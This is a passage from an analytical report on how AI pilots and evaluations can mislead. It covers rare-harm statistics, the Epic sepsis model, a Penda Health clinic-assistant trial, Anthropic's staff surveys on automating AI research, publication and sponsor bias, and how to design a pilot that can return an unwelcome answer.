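Wisconsin checked accuracy on a larger scale by having a language model score 7,966 notes. The average was 4.44 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.93. An average that high and a spread that wide are possible together only if some notes scored below 3. The average doesn't show how many did or whether their errors mattered to the patient. A language model can also overlook mistakes that a specialist would catch.

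In a pilot before the Wisconsin trial, professional coders, who assign the diagnosis codes used for billing, found that the accuracy of diagnosis codes had fallen from 79% to 35%. Accuracy recovered after the hospital introduced a new note template and trained its staff. In the trial, notes written with the AI scribe matched the final billing diagnoses better than notes written without it.

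## What pilots miss about safety: a sepsis alarm, a clinic assistant and staff surveys at an AI developer

Hospitals can find errors in clinical notes by checking a few hundred notes. Rarer, more serious harms are much harder to catch, and choosing careful users for a pilot makes these harms even rarer.

Suppose one in 200 of an assistant's drafts contains a serious mistake. Careful pilot users catch 95% of these mistakes before sending the draft, so one draft in 4,000 does harm. After the rollout, busier colleagues using the same software catch only 70%, so one draft in 667 does harm, six times the pilot's rate. A pilot of 2,000 drafts would have a 61% chance of causing no harm.

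Other choices that hide harm are often sensible in themselves. Organisations start with low-stakes work because mistakes do less harm there, but this leaves few opportunities for a serious mistake during the pilot. Pilot users may get training and quick answers from a support team that could not give the same attention to the whole staff. A three-month pilot may end before people grow tired of checking output that is nearly always right.

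In many pilots, the organisation learns about errors only if users notice and report them. Users may miss an error, or correct it without reporting it. Someone who has already sent a false figure to a minister also has a reason not to report it.

### What a clean record can rule out

When a pilot records no case of a particular harm, a short calculation shows how common that harm could still be. If each use has a chance p of causing it, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time solves

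(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the rate.

Copilot users at the Department for Business and Trade logged 1,424 uses in their diaries. Some users reported that Copilot produced false information, so the rule of three can't be applied to that kind of error. But suppose that none of the 1,424 uses showed a confidential document to the wrong person. The upper limit on the rate of such disclosures would then be 3 ÷ 1,424, or about 2 per 1,000 uses. At 500,000 uses a day, roughly one for each licence in NHS England's rollout, that would allow about 1,000 cases a day. This is the highest plausible rate, and the true rate could be zero.

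The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed every case. If users notice and report only a share d of them, the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d).

| Share of cases noticed and reported | Upper limit per 1,000 uses | Cases a day at 500,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1 | 1,050 |
| Half | 4.2 | 2,110 |
| One in ten | 21 | 10,530 |

A pilot that relies on users' reports cannot work out d from those reports.

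The 1,424 uses weren't independent either, because they came from only 300 diaries. If the harm depends mainly on the person, for instance on whether they ever check who can open a file, the number of people matters more than the number of uses. In the extreme case, the effective sample size is 300, and the limit is 1 in 100. The rule also doesn't correct for selection. About four in five of the diaries came from volunteers, and the limit applies only to people and tasks like theirs.

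The diaries recorded 2% of Copilot uses in the pilot, if a use is roughly the same as an action on Microsoft's dashboard. The dashboard showed an average of 72 actions per user over the three months, or about 72,000 for the department's 1,000 licences. At the upper limit, about 150 confidential documents could have reached the wrong person during the pilot without one appearing in a diary.

Lowering the limit to one case in 100,000 would take 300,000 uses without a case, more than most departments could log by hand.

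### A sepsis alarm that did worse in other hospitals

Staff find it especially hard to report the cases an alarm misses, because a missed case produces no alert. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the electronic patient records supplier Epic, scored hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment improves the chance of survival. Nurses could see when the model raised a false alarm. But if a patient developed sepsis after their score had stayed low, staff might reasonably have concluded that nobody could have predicted it.

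The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. In 2021, a study at an outside hospital found performance well below that. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three outside studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70.

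Epic's figures may still have been correct for its three sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Nearly all the variation in the pooled studies reflected real differences between settings rather than random error. As with Opower's first utilities, results from a few early sites did not reliably predict results elsewhere, however carefully the developer measured them.

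The scoring method can also make an alarm look better than it is. The same paper notes that many researchers judge these models by patient, for example by using each patient's highest score. A patient in hospital for a week gets many scores, and if the highest comes after doctors have already started treatment, the model gets credit for a warning that came too late to help.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than the first version's. But results still varied widely between institutions, and staff received many alerts. The share of correct alerts was low, so most were probably false.

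A model can rank patients well and still produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. An alarm catches 40 of them but also goes off for 15% of the other 950, or about 142 patients. Fewer than one alert in four is correct, even though these rates are consistent with an AUROC of about 0.9. Staff who learn that most alerts are wrong may start to ignore them, but a short pilot could end before that happens.

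The validation study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients, and notes that health systems commonly install such tools without this test. A hospital can run an alarm silently for a few months and compare its scores with the patients' later diagnoses, which would reveal missed cases that no user could report.

### A clinic assistant with a comparison group

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used silent running as part of a larger study. Its assistant, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, at several points during a visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

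*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The trial covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For clinicians without it, the software recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 doctors then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that the study concerned AI.

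The error rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions. The main period began in March, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult, main period | With AI Consult, main period | Relative reduction, main period | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
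| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 4% |

Comparing the two groups' error rates gives much better safety evidence than counting complaints. If AI Consult had caused as many errors as it prevented, the groups would have had similar error rates, even if nobody had traced any errors to the tool. But the comparison shows only the net effect, so preventing 100 errors and causing 20 gives the same result as preventing 80 and causing none.

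Penda also collected safety reports, which any member of staff can file. Staff filed 12 during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. The doctors on the panel found treatment errors in about half of all visits. At that rate, about 20,000 visits would have involved a treatment error, or about 1,700 for every safety report. Most of these errors probably did little harm, and two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. Even so, the figures suggest that little of what goes wrong reaches a reporting system.

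The tool's advice did not create a new risk in any of the 12 reports. With no such cases in the AI group's 20,589 visits, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5 harmful cases per 10,000 visits, or 58 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. This assumes staff reported every case. If they reported one in ten, the limit is about 580 a year. Some bad advice may have gone unreported, since one clinician wrote in the closing survey that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead".

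Two of the reports concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain died in the group without access to the AI, after the hidden software had raised several red alerts. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died although the tool had recommended giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw that alert, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. A pilot has to test the whole system, including whether correct advice appears on the clinician's screen.

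An audit of an earlier version had given Penda the confidence to go ahead. Its quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases, could rate 99 of them and judged none of the outputs unsafe. By the rule of three, the true rate of unsafe outputs could still have been as high as about 3%, or 12,000 visits a year. The audit was a good reason to run a larger study with a comparison group, but weak grounds for ending the safety evaluation.

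### What Penda's promotion added

After the first month, Penda found that clinicians with the tool were barely more likely than those without it to resolve the problems behind red alerts. It then actively promoted the tool. Champions coached colleagues at each clinic, and managers sent clinicians their own rates of unresolved red alerts and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

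Korom and colleagues credit this campaign with much of the tool's success. They may be right, but Penda also improved the software during the first month by speeding up slow responses and adjusting the alerts. Chance alone could also explain the difference between the two periods in diagnosis and treatment, according to a rough calculation from the published margins of error. In any case, a clinic that buys the software without the coaching may not get the 13% reduction in treatment errors.

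The campaign may also have affected the measurement. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. The doctors on the panel judged the care from those notes, so a clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now wrote it down would appear to have improved. This could explain part of the fall in history-taking errors, the largest of the four. It's less likely to explain why clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medicine less often. When OpenAI's models graded the same kind of records, they found a larger benefit than the doctors did, with 19–22% fewer treatment errors. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because one language model was grading notes that another had helped to shape.

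Visits took longer with the tool, requiring a median of 16.4 minutes of a clinician's attention compared with 13.0 without it. Preventing one treatment error therefore took roughly 48 minutes of extra work, spread over 14 visits. That may be well worth it, but an organisation that measured only time saved would have rejected the tool.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly recover better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size. Patients' own judgement may also be a poor measure of safety. Those who the panel judged had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3%). They may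 have been content because they left with a prescription.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors on the panel. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random allocation and blind rating limited how much an advocate could bias the main result, and the authors reported that visits took longer and that patient outcomes were unclear. The survey was more vulnerable to bias from enthusiasm. All 36 clinicians who had the tool and answered said that it had improved the quality of their care, but 21 others did not answer.

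Penda was also an unusual place to test such a tool. It had years of experience with decision support, and an earlier system without AI had helped raise its adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A less organised clinic might have more errors to prevent but find it harder to get clinicians to act on alerts, so the effect elsewhere could be larger or smaller.

### Asking the heaviest users at Anthropic

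Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used staff surveys for a different safety question, whether a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it can, the company's safety policy requires stronger protections. Anthropic publishes its assessment in a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks. The card for Claude 4, from May 2025, already lists a survey of internal use. Surveys became more important as newer models reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests.

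For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic had decided to rule out the dangerous capability if fewer than half thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. None thought it could, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median estimate was a doubling of productivity.

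Surveying heavy users was prudent here because the dangerous mistake is to miss a capability that the model has, though it would be a serious flaw in a pilot meant to inform a purchase. Heavy users know how to get the most out of a model and are likely to have seen its best work. If even they think it cannot replace a junior researcher, their answer is more convincing than the same answer from people who seldom use it.

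Which direction of error is safe therefore depends on the decision.

| Decision | Mistake to guard against | People whose results err on the safe side |
|---|---|---|
| Buy an assistant for all staff | Expecting too much benefit | Staff who did not ask for it |
| Let staff use it with little supervision | Missing a harm | Staff with the least time or knowledge to check its output |
| Declare that a model can't replace researchers | Missing a capability | Its most skilled and frequent users |

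How risky it is to rely on a particular group depends on which of these questions is being asked. Anthropic's heaviest users are well suited to finding out what a model can do, but they would be a poor sample for estimating how often it misleads ordinary users.

### The biases that heavy users bring with them

Skilled respondents can still understate a model's abilities, and the people in these surveys work for the company that wants to release the model. The next survey, of 16 staff, was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw a "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in that survey.

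METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey questions more closely. The survey's title and introduction told staff that their answers would help to rule the capability in or out. The key question, in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", was whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was zero. This scale is far too coarse to show that a risk is very low, and METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

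Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR called this statement inaccurate and expected the company to correct it.

Checking only the worrying answers biases the count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of 16 staff really think the chance is at least 50%. One of them misreads the question and ticks "unlikely", while two colleagues make the opposite mistake, so the first count is five. Following up with those five corrects the two mistaken answers among them and lowers the count to three, one fewer than the true number. To find the fourth person, Anthropic would also have had to question the other 11.

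The small samples also limit the conclusion. Even when none of 18 people says yes, up to about 15% of similar staff might. METR's own trials had also led it to doubt that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the survey, including METR's own tests and months of public use without a credible report of such automation. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but removed nothing from it.

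### What the later system cards use

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people again, this time about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. The company did not follow up with respondents this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. Publishing the original answers gives readers a better view of the disagreement.

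Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is a geometric mean. The median may differ, but it was probably also above three, the limit Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5. The company had warned then that its thresholds were likely to change. It now argued that faster researchers do not speed up research by the same factor, because promising ideas also need computing power to test, and estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. The argument is plausible, but a company that can change its limit as the answers rise has more room to reach the conclusion it prefers than DWP had, since DWP fixed its main analysis before it collected any data.

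Anthropic gave its own daily experience as the main reason for deciding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, and concluded that each contribution was real but smaller or of a different kind than it had first seemed. The company did not look for contributions that staff had failed to credit to the model, and it acknowledged that following up only the positive claims had introduced some selection bias.

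Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) no longer uses a staff survey to make this judgement. The company still gives the most weight to its own daily use of the model, and collects examples of work in which the model fell short of a skilled researcher. It has added a test, CoBench, which gives a model an old snapshot of Anthropic's code, documents and messages and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

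CoBench is better than asking for opinions because it compares each answer with a known cause. However, it covers only problems that engineers managed to solve, and another model grades the answers. The company also tracks whether its research is speeding up, but it withholds many of those measures as sensitive and says they would be slow to show a very recent acceleration.

METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, using ten working days of access to the model, benchmark scores from Anthropic and an interview with one of the company's researchers. The model was especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success but remained below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. The interviewed researcher had the same impression of these weaknesses. METR tentatively concluded that the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

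## What the cases share and where they differ: the size and direction of the bias

Five of the evaluations tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, and each reported a time saving in minutes a day or a figure that can be converted to minutes a day.

| Evaluation | Design | Who chose the people | Outcome | Share who answered | Evaluator's interest | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England | Case studies | Organisations nominated their successes | Users' estimates | 86 (or 69) cases from over 30,000 users | Accenture, the reported author, sells Copilot projects | 43 |
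| Cross-government trial | Survey at the end | Departments, partly from volunteers | Users' estimates | 36% | The trial was part of a drive for AI adoption | 26 |
| DWP | Survey of users and non-users | Staff volunteered, or managers and colleagues put them forward | Staff's own figures for eight tasks | 48% of users, 27% of non-users | The department's own analysts | 19 per task |
| HMRC | Random licences, apparently without a comparison group | Chance, across the department's roles | Users' estimates, corrected for who answered | Not given | The department judged its own trial | About 12 |
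| 66 large firms | Randomised trial | Firms picked participants, and chance picked the licence holders | Logged time on email | No survey; email logs for 90% of participants | Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft | 15 for everyone offered Copilot, 43 for regular users |

The last row divides the weekly email savings that Dillon and colleagues found by five working days.

The first four estimates fall as the method of choosing people gets stricter, from nominated successes to randomly allocated licences. Selection would produce a fall like this, so the sequence is some evidence of it. But several other things also change from row to row, so the 31-minute drop from 43 to 12 may not all be bias.

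HMRC employs different staff from a hospital, and tax workers had reported equally small savings in an earlier survey without HMRC's corrections. The studies also measure different outcomes. DWP's 19 minutes is an average per task, while its users' direct answers about the whole day average about 37 minutes by the cross-government method. With that figure in the table, the sequence would be 43, 26, 37, 12 and would no longer fall steadily. The email figure excludes any time Copilot saved or added in other work, and it comes from the product's first year.

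Selection may also have lowered some of these figures. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, most of the 66 firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the experiment because each participant had only an even chance of a licence. If firms gave priority to the people they expected to benefit most, the 15-minute figure may be too low for the workforce as a whole. High expectations can also lower survey results. Office Watch mentions a 14-week trial with 218 people at Australia's Treasury in 2024, in which staff rated Copilot less useful than they had expected.

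Comparisons within a single study measure the bias more cleanly, because the staff, dates and tool stay the same. Counting wasted and extra work more than halved the estimate from the Department for Business and Trade's diaries. At UCLA, nearly half of the apparent gain from the scribe Nabla also appeared in the comparison group. At DWP, however, adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimate. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of starting with keen users. The best evidence on that comes from a field where one company ran the same programme many times.

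### Early sites and late sites

In the 2015 version of the study of Opower, whose letters compare neighbours' electricity use, Allcott reports that households at the first ten sites cut their electricity use by about 1.7%, while the next 101 sites averaged 1.26%. Anyone who took the early sites as typical would have overestimated the savings at the later sites by about a third.

Adjusting for differences between households didn't help. One method left the prediction too high by a third, and another made it too high by half. Later sites had three times as many homes with electric heating, which tend to save more, so the second method raised the forecast while actual savings fell. Site by site, predicted and actual savings showed no correlation.

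In an even earlier experiment, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as at Opower's first ten sites. For-profit utilities joined later, once others had shown that the programme worked, and tended to get smaller savings, perhaps because their customers were less engaged.

The mechanism behind the bias applies to AI pilots better than the estimate of its size does. In both cases, keen organisations and heavy users tend to go first. But Opower's letters arrived automatically, and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year, so Allcott's gap includes almost no self-selection by individuals. In an AI pilot, selection can occur among organisations and again among their staff, who must also use the tool before it saves any time. This suggests a gap larger than a third. However,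 Opower's letter stayed much the same from site to site, whereas late buyers of an AI tool usually get a better model than early buyers did, which could make the gap smaller.

Allcott also found that a site's own before-and-after comparison, even adjusted for the weather, was a worse guide than randomised results from other sites. An organisation that dismisses a trial because it took place elsewhere may therefore be misled more by a weak study of its own staff. The choice between the two is less clear for Copilot, because use varied so widely from firm to firm.

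### Published trials and the full record

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter about a benefit people can claim. Several governments have set up nudge units to test such changes. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial run by two of the largest units in the United States, a total of 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. In trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 33.4%. Across all the trials run by the two units, the average increase was 1.4 points, or 8.0%.

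DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small trials, explains about 70% of the difference. Differences between the nudges themselves account for most of the rest.

Selective publication exaggerates effects more when trials are small, as an invented example shows. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points, and journals publish only statistically significant increases. If a small trial has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 4 points, its estimate must reach about 7.8 points to be significant. About one such trial in twenty reaches that threshold by chance, and the estimates from those trials average 9.5 points. A large trial with a standard error of half a point needs an estimate of only about 1 point. Four in five large trials reach it, and their estimates average 1.6 points, close to the true effect.

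The average in the journals was six times the average in the full record, but dividing a pilot's result by six wouldn't reliably correct it. Journals favour statistically significant results, while organisations choose which pilots to publicise for other reasons. The UK departments also published evaluations with lukewarm findings. The effect of small numbers applies to AI pilots too. Ten teams of eight people will usually produce a wider spread of average savings than ten teams of 800, so a success story about the best small team is more misleading. To measure the distortion in AI pilots directly, researchers would need a list of every pilot an organisation had run, including those it never wrote up.

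In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) compared the nudge units' results with predictions by academics and practitioners. Most forecasters guessed too high, but people who worked on nudges professionally were almost perfectly calibrated. Evidently, people close to a programme aren't always overoptimistic about it. The practitioners had probably learned from many disappointing trials, which a champion who hears mainly about successes can't do.

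### Who pays for the study

The largest body of evidence on evaluators' interests comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 40 of every 100 studies with other funding reported that the product worked, about 51 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

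The sponsored studies randomised patients and followed them up as well as the other studies did, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. Cochrane concludes that the bias comes from something these standard quality checks don't pick up. A sponsor could, for instance, test its drug against a weak alternative and do everything else properly. In an AI trial, the equivalent would be a careful randomised comparison on tasks picked to suit the product.

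The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less with their results. This finding rests on only six papers, but something similar happened in two of the NHS cases. The Great Ormond Street evaluation's summary listed better satisfaction with accuracy, although clinicians' ratings hadn't improved, and the government's release on Copilot used the highest of several estimates. Readers can avoid some of this bias by going straight to the results tables.

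The medical figures apply most closely to AI studies that the product's maker paid for or staffed, such as the 66-firm experiment or OpenAI's study with Penda Health. They apply less well to a department judging software it bought from somebody else, because the department earns nothing from further sales. They also can't be used to adjust a reported time saving, because they show how often results were favourable, not how much they were inflated. For harms, the review found only four papers, and the plausible ratios ranged from 0.64 to 2.93, too wide a range to show whether sponsors' studies make products look safer.

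### The case for starting with enthusiasts

Organisations can still reasonably begin with enthusiasts. A pilot with keen, well-trained users is a cheap way to test whether a tool can work at all, because if they can't save time with it, their less interested colleagues probably won't either. On a rough estimate, each NHS England user had to save a little over 3 minutes per working day to cover the cost of a licence. If enthusiasts had saved only 2 minutes a day when timed, NHS England could have stopped at the pilot. A timed saving of 20 minutes would have justified a wider trial, but it would not have shown how much time the average user would save.

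The reasoning fails when the keenest people are not the ones who gain most. In the call-centre study, novices gained a great deal and the strongest agents gained little, so a pilot limited to the strongest agents could have led to a useful tool being rejected. The open-source developers in METR's study also had little to gain, since they already knew their projects very well. An organisation should have some reason to think its enthusiasts would benefit more than their colleagues before it treats their disappointment as final.

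Enthusiasts are also good at finding uses. They put up with early faults, try the tool on odd jobs and work out which instructions produce a usable draft. A random sample would find fewer uses for the same effort, because many of its members would hardly open the tool. Enthusiasts produce a list of promising tasks, but someone still has to find out how often those tasks come up in other people's work.

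Supporters of such pilots also argue that future benefits may be larger than the results suggest. People improve with practice, models get better, and an assistant may be more useful once colleagues have it too. All three points have some merit. The developers METR studied were slower with AI in early 2025 and probably faster with it a year later. In the 66-firm experiment, the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, and Dillon and colleagues expected larger changes once whole organisations had adapted.

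But the same experiment shows that the benefits don't grow automatically. The share of licence holders who used Copilot in a given week peaked at 55% when the licences arrived and settled at around 37% in the last two months. The saving on email appeared in the first month and persisted, so there is little sign that people needed long practice to get it. Dillon and colleagues also split participants by how many of their close colleagues had Copilot and found no significant difference in the effects. But even in the half with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, so the experiment could have missed a benefit that appears when everyone has one.

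Savings would also have to grow a lot after the pilot to make up for selection. In the invented organisation of 1,000 staff, the pilot's users actually saved an average of 25 minutes a day, while the whole workforce would have averaged 10. Practice and better models would have to multiply everyone's saving by 2.5 for the workforce average to reach the pilot's figure. This could happen with a tool that improves quickly, but the pilot is not evidence that it will.

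The argument from later growth is most convincing when users are still getting faster as the pilot ends, or when the supplier has since released a clearly better model. It is weak when the gains depend on effort that only enthusiasts will make, such as spending evenings learning to write better instructions. It also fails when a rollout creates work that a small pilot doesn't, as happened in software teams whose colleagues had to review much more code.

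### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

People who think AI is overrated can select their evidence too. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that only about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, and that the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit. Fortune took this from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, a project on AI agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The figure soon became one of the most widely repeated statistics about AI, usually as "95% of AI pilots fail".

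The report's own numbers don't support that wording. Wiblin (2026) notes on the 80,000 Hours podcast that 60% of the organisations in the study had looked into custom AI tools for specific tasks, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. Most of the 95% therefore never ran such a pilot. Of those that did run one, a quarter succeeded.

The figure also leaves out general-purpose language models, the most common kind of AI. The same chart gives them a success figure of 40%, as Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) points out, and a journalist could have used that number to write the opposite headline.

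A pilot counted as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, and the report defined neither word. A tool that broke even, or that began to pay off in the eighth month, counted as a failure. BigDATAwire makes the same criticism and adds that the report hardly explains how it calculated the 95%. By the report's standard, the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot pilot would probably count as a failure, since it found no evidence of higher productivity. But the department had barely measured productivity, and a definition that treats "no evidence" as "no effect" will classify many pilots as failures at organisations that keep poor records.

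The sample was small. Fortune reported 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, but according to Wiblin the report itself lists 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three companies. Three successes out of 52 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. The corrected success rate is no more precise, because three successes among about ten pilots are compatible with a rate from 7% to 65%. Wiblin's arithmetic is right, and so is the conclusion that the study is too weak to show much about AI in either direction.

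Another result in the report is hard to reconcile with either rate. BigDATAwire quotes the report as finding that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and internal projects 33%. If those percentages describe the same pilots, the overall rate must be between 33% and 67%, which is above a quarter and far above 5%. The report presumably used different samples or a looser definition of deployment for this comparison.

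The authors had an interest in the result. According to Wiblin, all four worked on AI agents, two at MIT, one at Microsoft and one at a start-up. The report concluded that existing tools fell short because they didn't learn or remember, recommended agent systems instead and named NANDA as one of the best ways forward. They may well have believed this before they had anything to sell. Still, their position shows that advocacy bias can make AI products look bad, since someone promoting a new kind of tool benefits when the current kind appears to fail.

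Even the written summary published with the rebuttal contains an error of this type. In the episode, Wiblin says that staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used AI for work, but the summary says that over 90% of staff did, which is a much larger claim.

### Reported savings and pay records in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, gives better grounds for caution. It surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including customer support, teaching and software development. Of the 115,000 workers invited in late 2024, about 25,000 from 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers.

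The response rate was only about 22%, but the researchers drew their sample from official registers, so people could be included without volunteering for a pilot. They also randomly varied the reward for taking part, which let them check whether people who needed more persuasion differed from those who answered readily. The findings held up.

Humlum and Vestergaard then matched the answers with official records of each person's pay and hours, and compared how these had changed for chatbot users and non-users since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. They found no effect on pay or hours after two years, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains.

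Many of these workers were sure that chatbots saved them time. In workplaces that encouraged staff to use them, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Those reports could be accurate even though pay and hours stayed the same, because workers can fill the time they save with more work for the same salary. About 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

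The Danish records are therefore compatible with the savings that users reported in the Copilot pilots, but they are evidence against budgeting for those savings to shrink the pay bill within two years. A saving of 43 minutes is nearly 10% of a 7.5-hour day, whereas 2% is 9 minutes.

In Humlum and Vestergaard's model, people take up chatbots according to how much they personally gain, so an employer's campaign to spread use beyond the first adopters tends to draw in workers who gain less. A pilot's average benefit should therefore fall after a rollout. In their survey, however, users in workplaces that encouraged chatbots reported larger benefits than users elsewhere. Encouragement may have helped people enough to outweigh the weaker gains of late adopters, though the researchers did not try to separate these two effects. The pattern held when they adjusted for differences between firms and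 in workers' tasks, so other differences between the workplaces are a less likely explanation.

They suggest that Danish workplaces may be at the bottom of a "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology at first takes up effort in training and reorganisation and raises productivity only later. Some of their findings fit this. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved integrating chatbots into the workplace, for instance by writing rules for their use, and another 35% involved checking AI output or policing its use. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and earnings rose faster for those who had, though they were too few to affect the average.

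But a tool with small, lasting benefits could produce the same two years of flat pay and hours. Records of output would help distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers' data on company finances ended in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared.

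## How to design a pilot that can give an unwelcome answer

Suppose a public agency with 10,000 office staff is considering an AI assistant. A licence costs £300 a year, including training and support. If staff time is worth £20 an hour, a licence pays for itself when it saves 15 hours a year, or 4 minutes on each of 225 working days. The agency could buy licences for everyone, for the staff who ask for one, or for nobody, and it plans a six-month pilot to help it choose.

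Before the pilot starts, the agency should write down which results would lead to which decision. The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026), a manual for teams trying out new public services, recommends agreeing early on the evidence that would lead a team to continue, change the idea, pause or stop. This guards against giving early good signs more weight than bad ones, and against continuing because of the effort already spent.

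The agency's rule is that it will buy licences for a group of staff if the tool passes some safety checks and, by the pilot's estimate, offering it to them saves at least 4 minutes a day on average. If managers already know they would buy licences for some staff whatever the pilot found, they don't need an evaluation and could spend the money on training.

### How many people it takes

The time people spend on routine work varies a lot, so two small groups can differ by several minutes a day through luck alone. A common approximation for the number of people needed is

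n = 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

where

- n is the number of people in each group;
- σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, here daily minutes of routine work;
- δ is the smallest average difference that the pilot should be able to detect.

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often a useless tool appears to have an effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the pilot has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ.

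| Situation | Average difference, minutes a day | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the tool uses it and saves 10 minutes | 10 | 576 |
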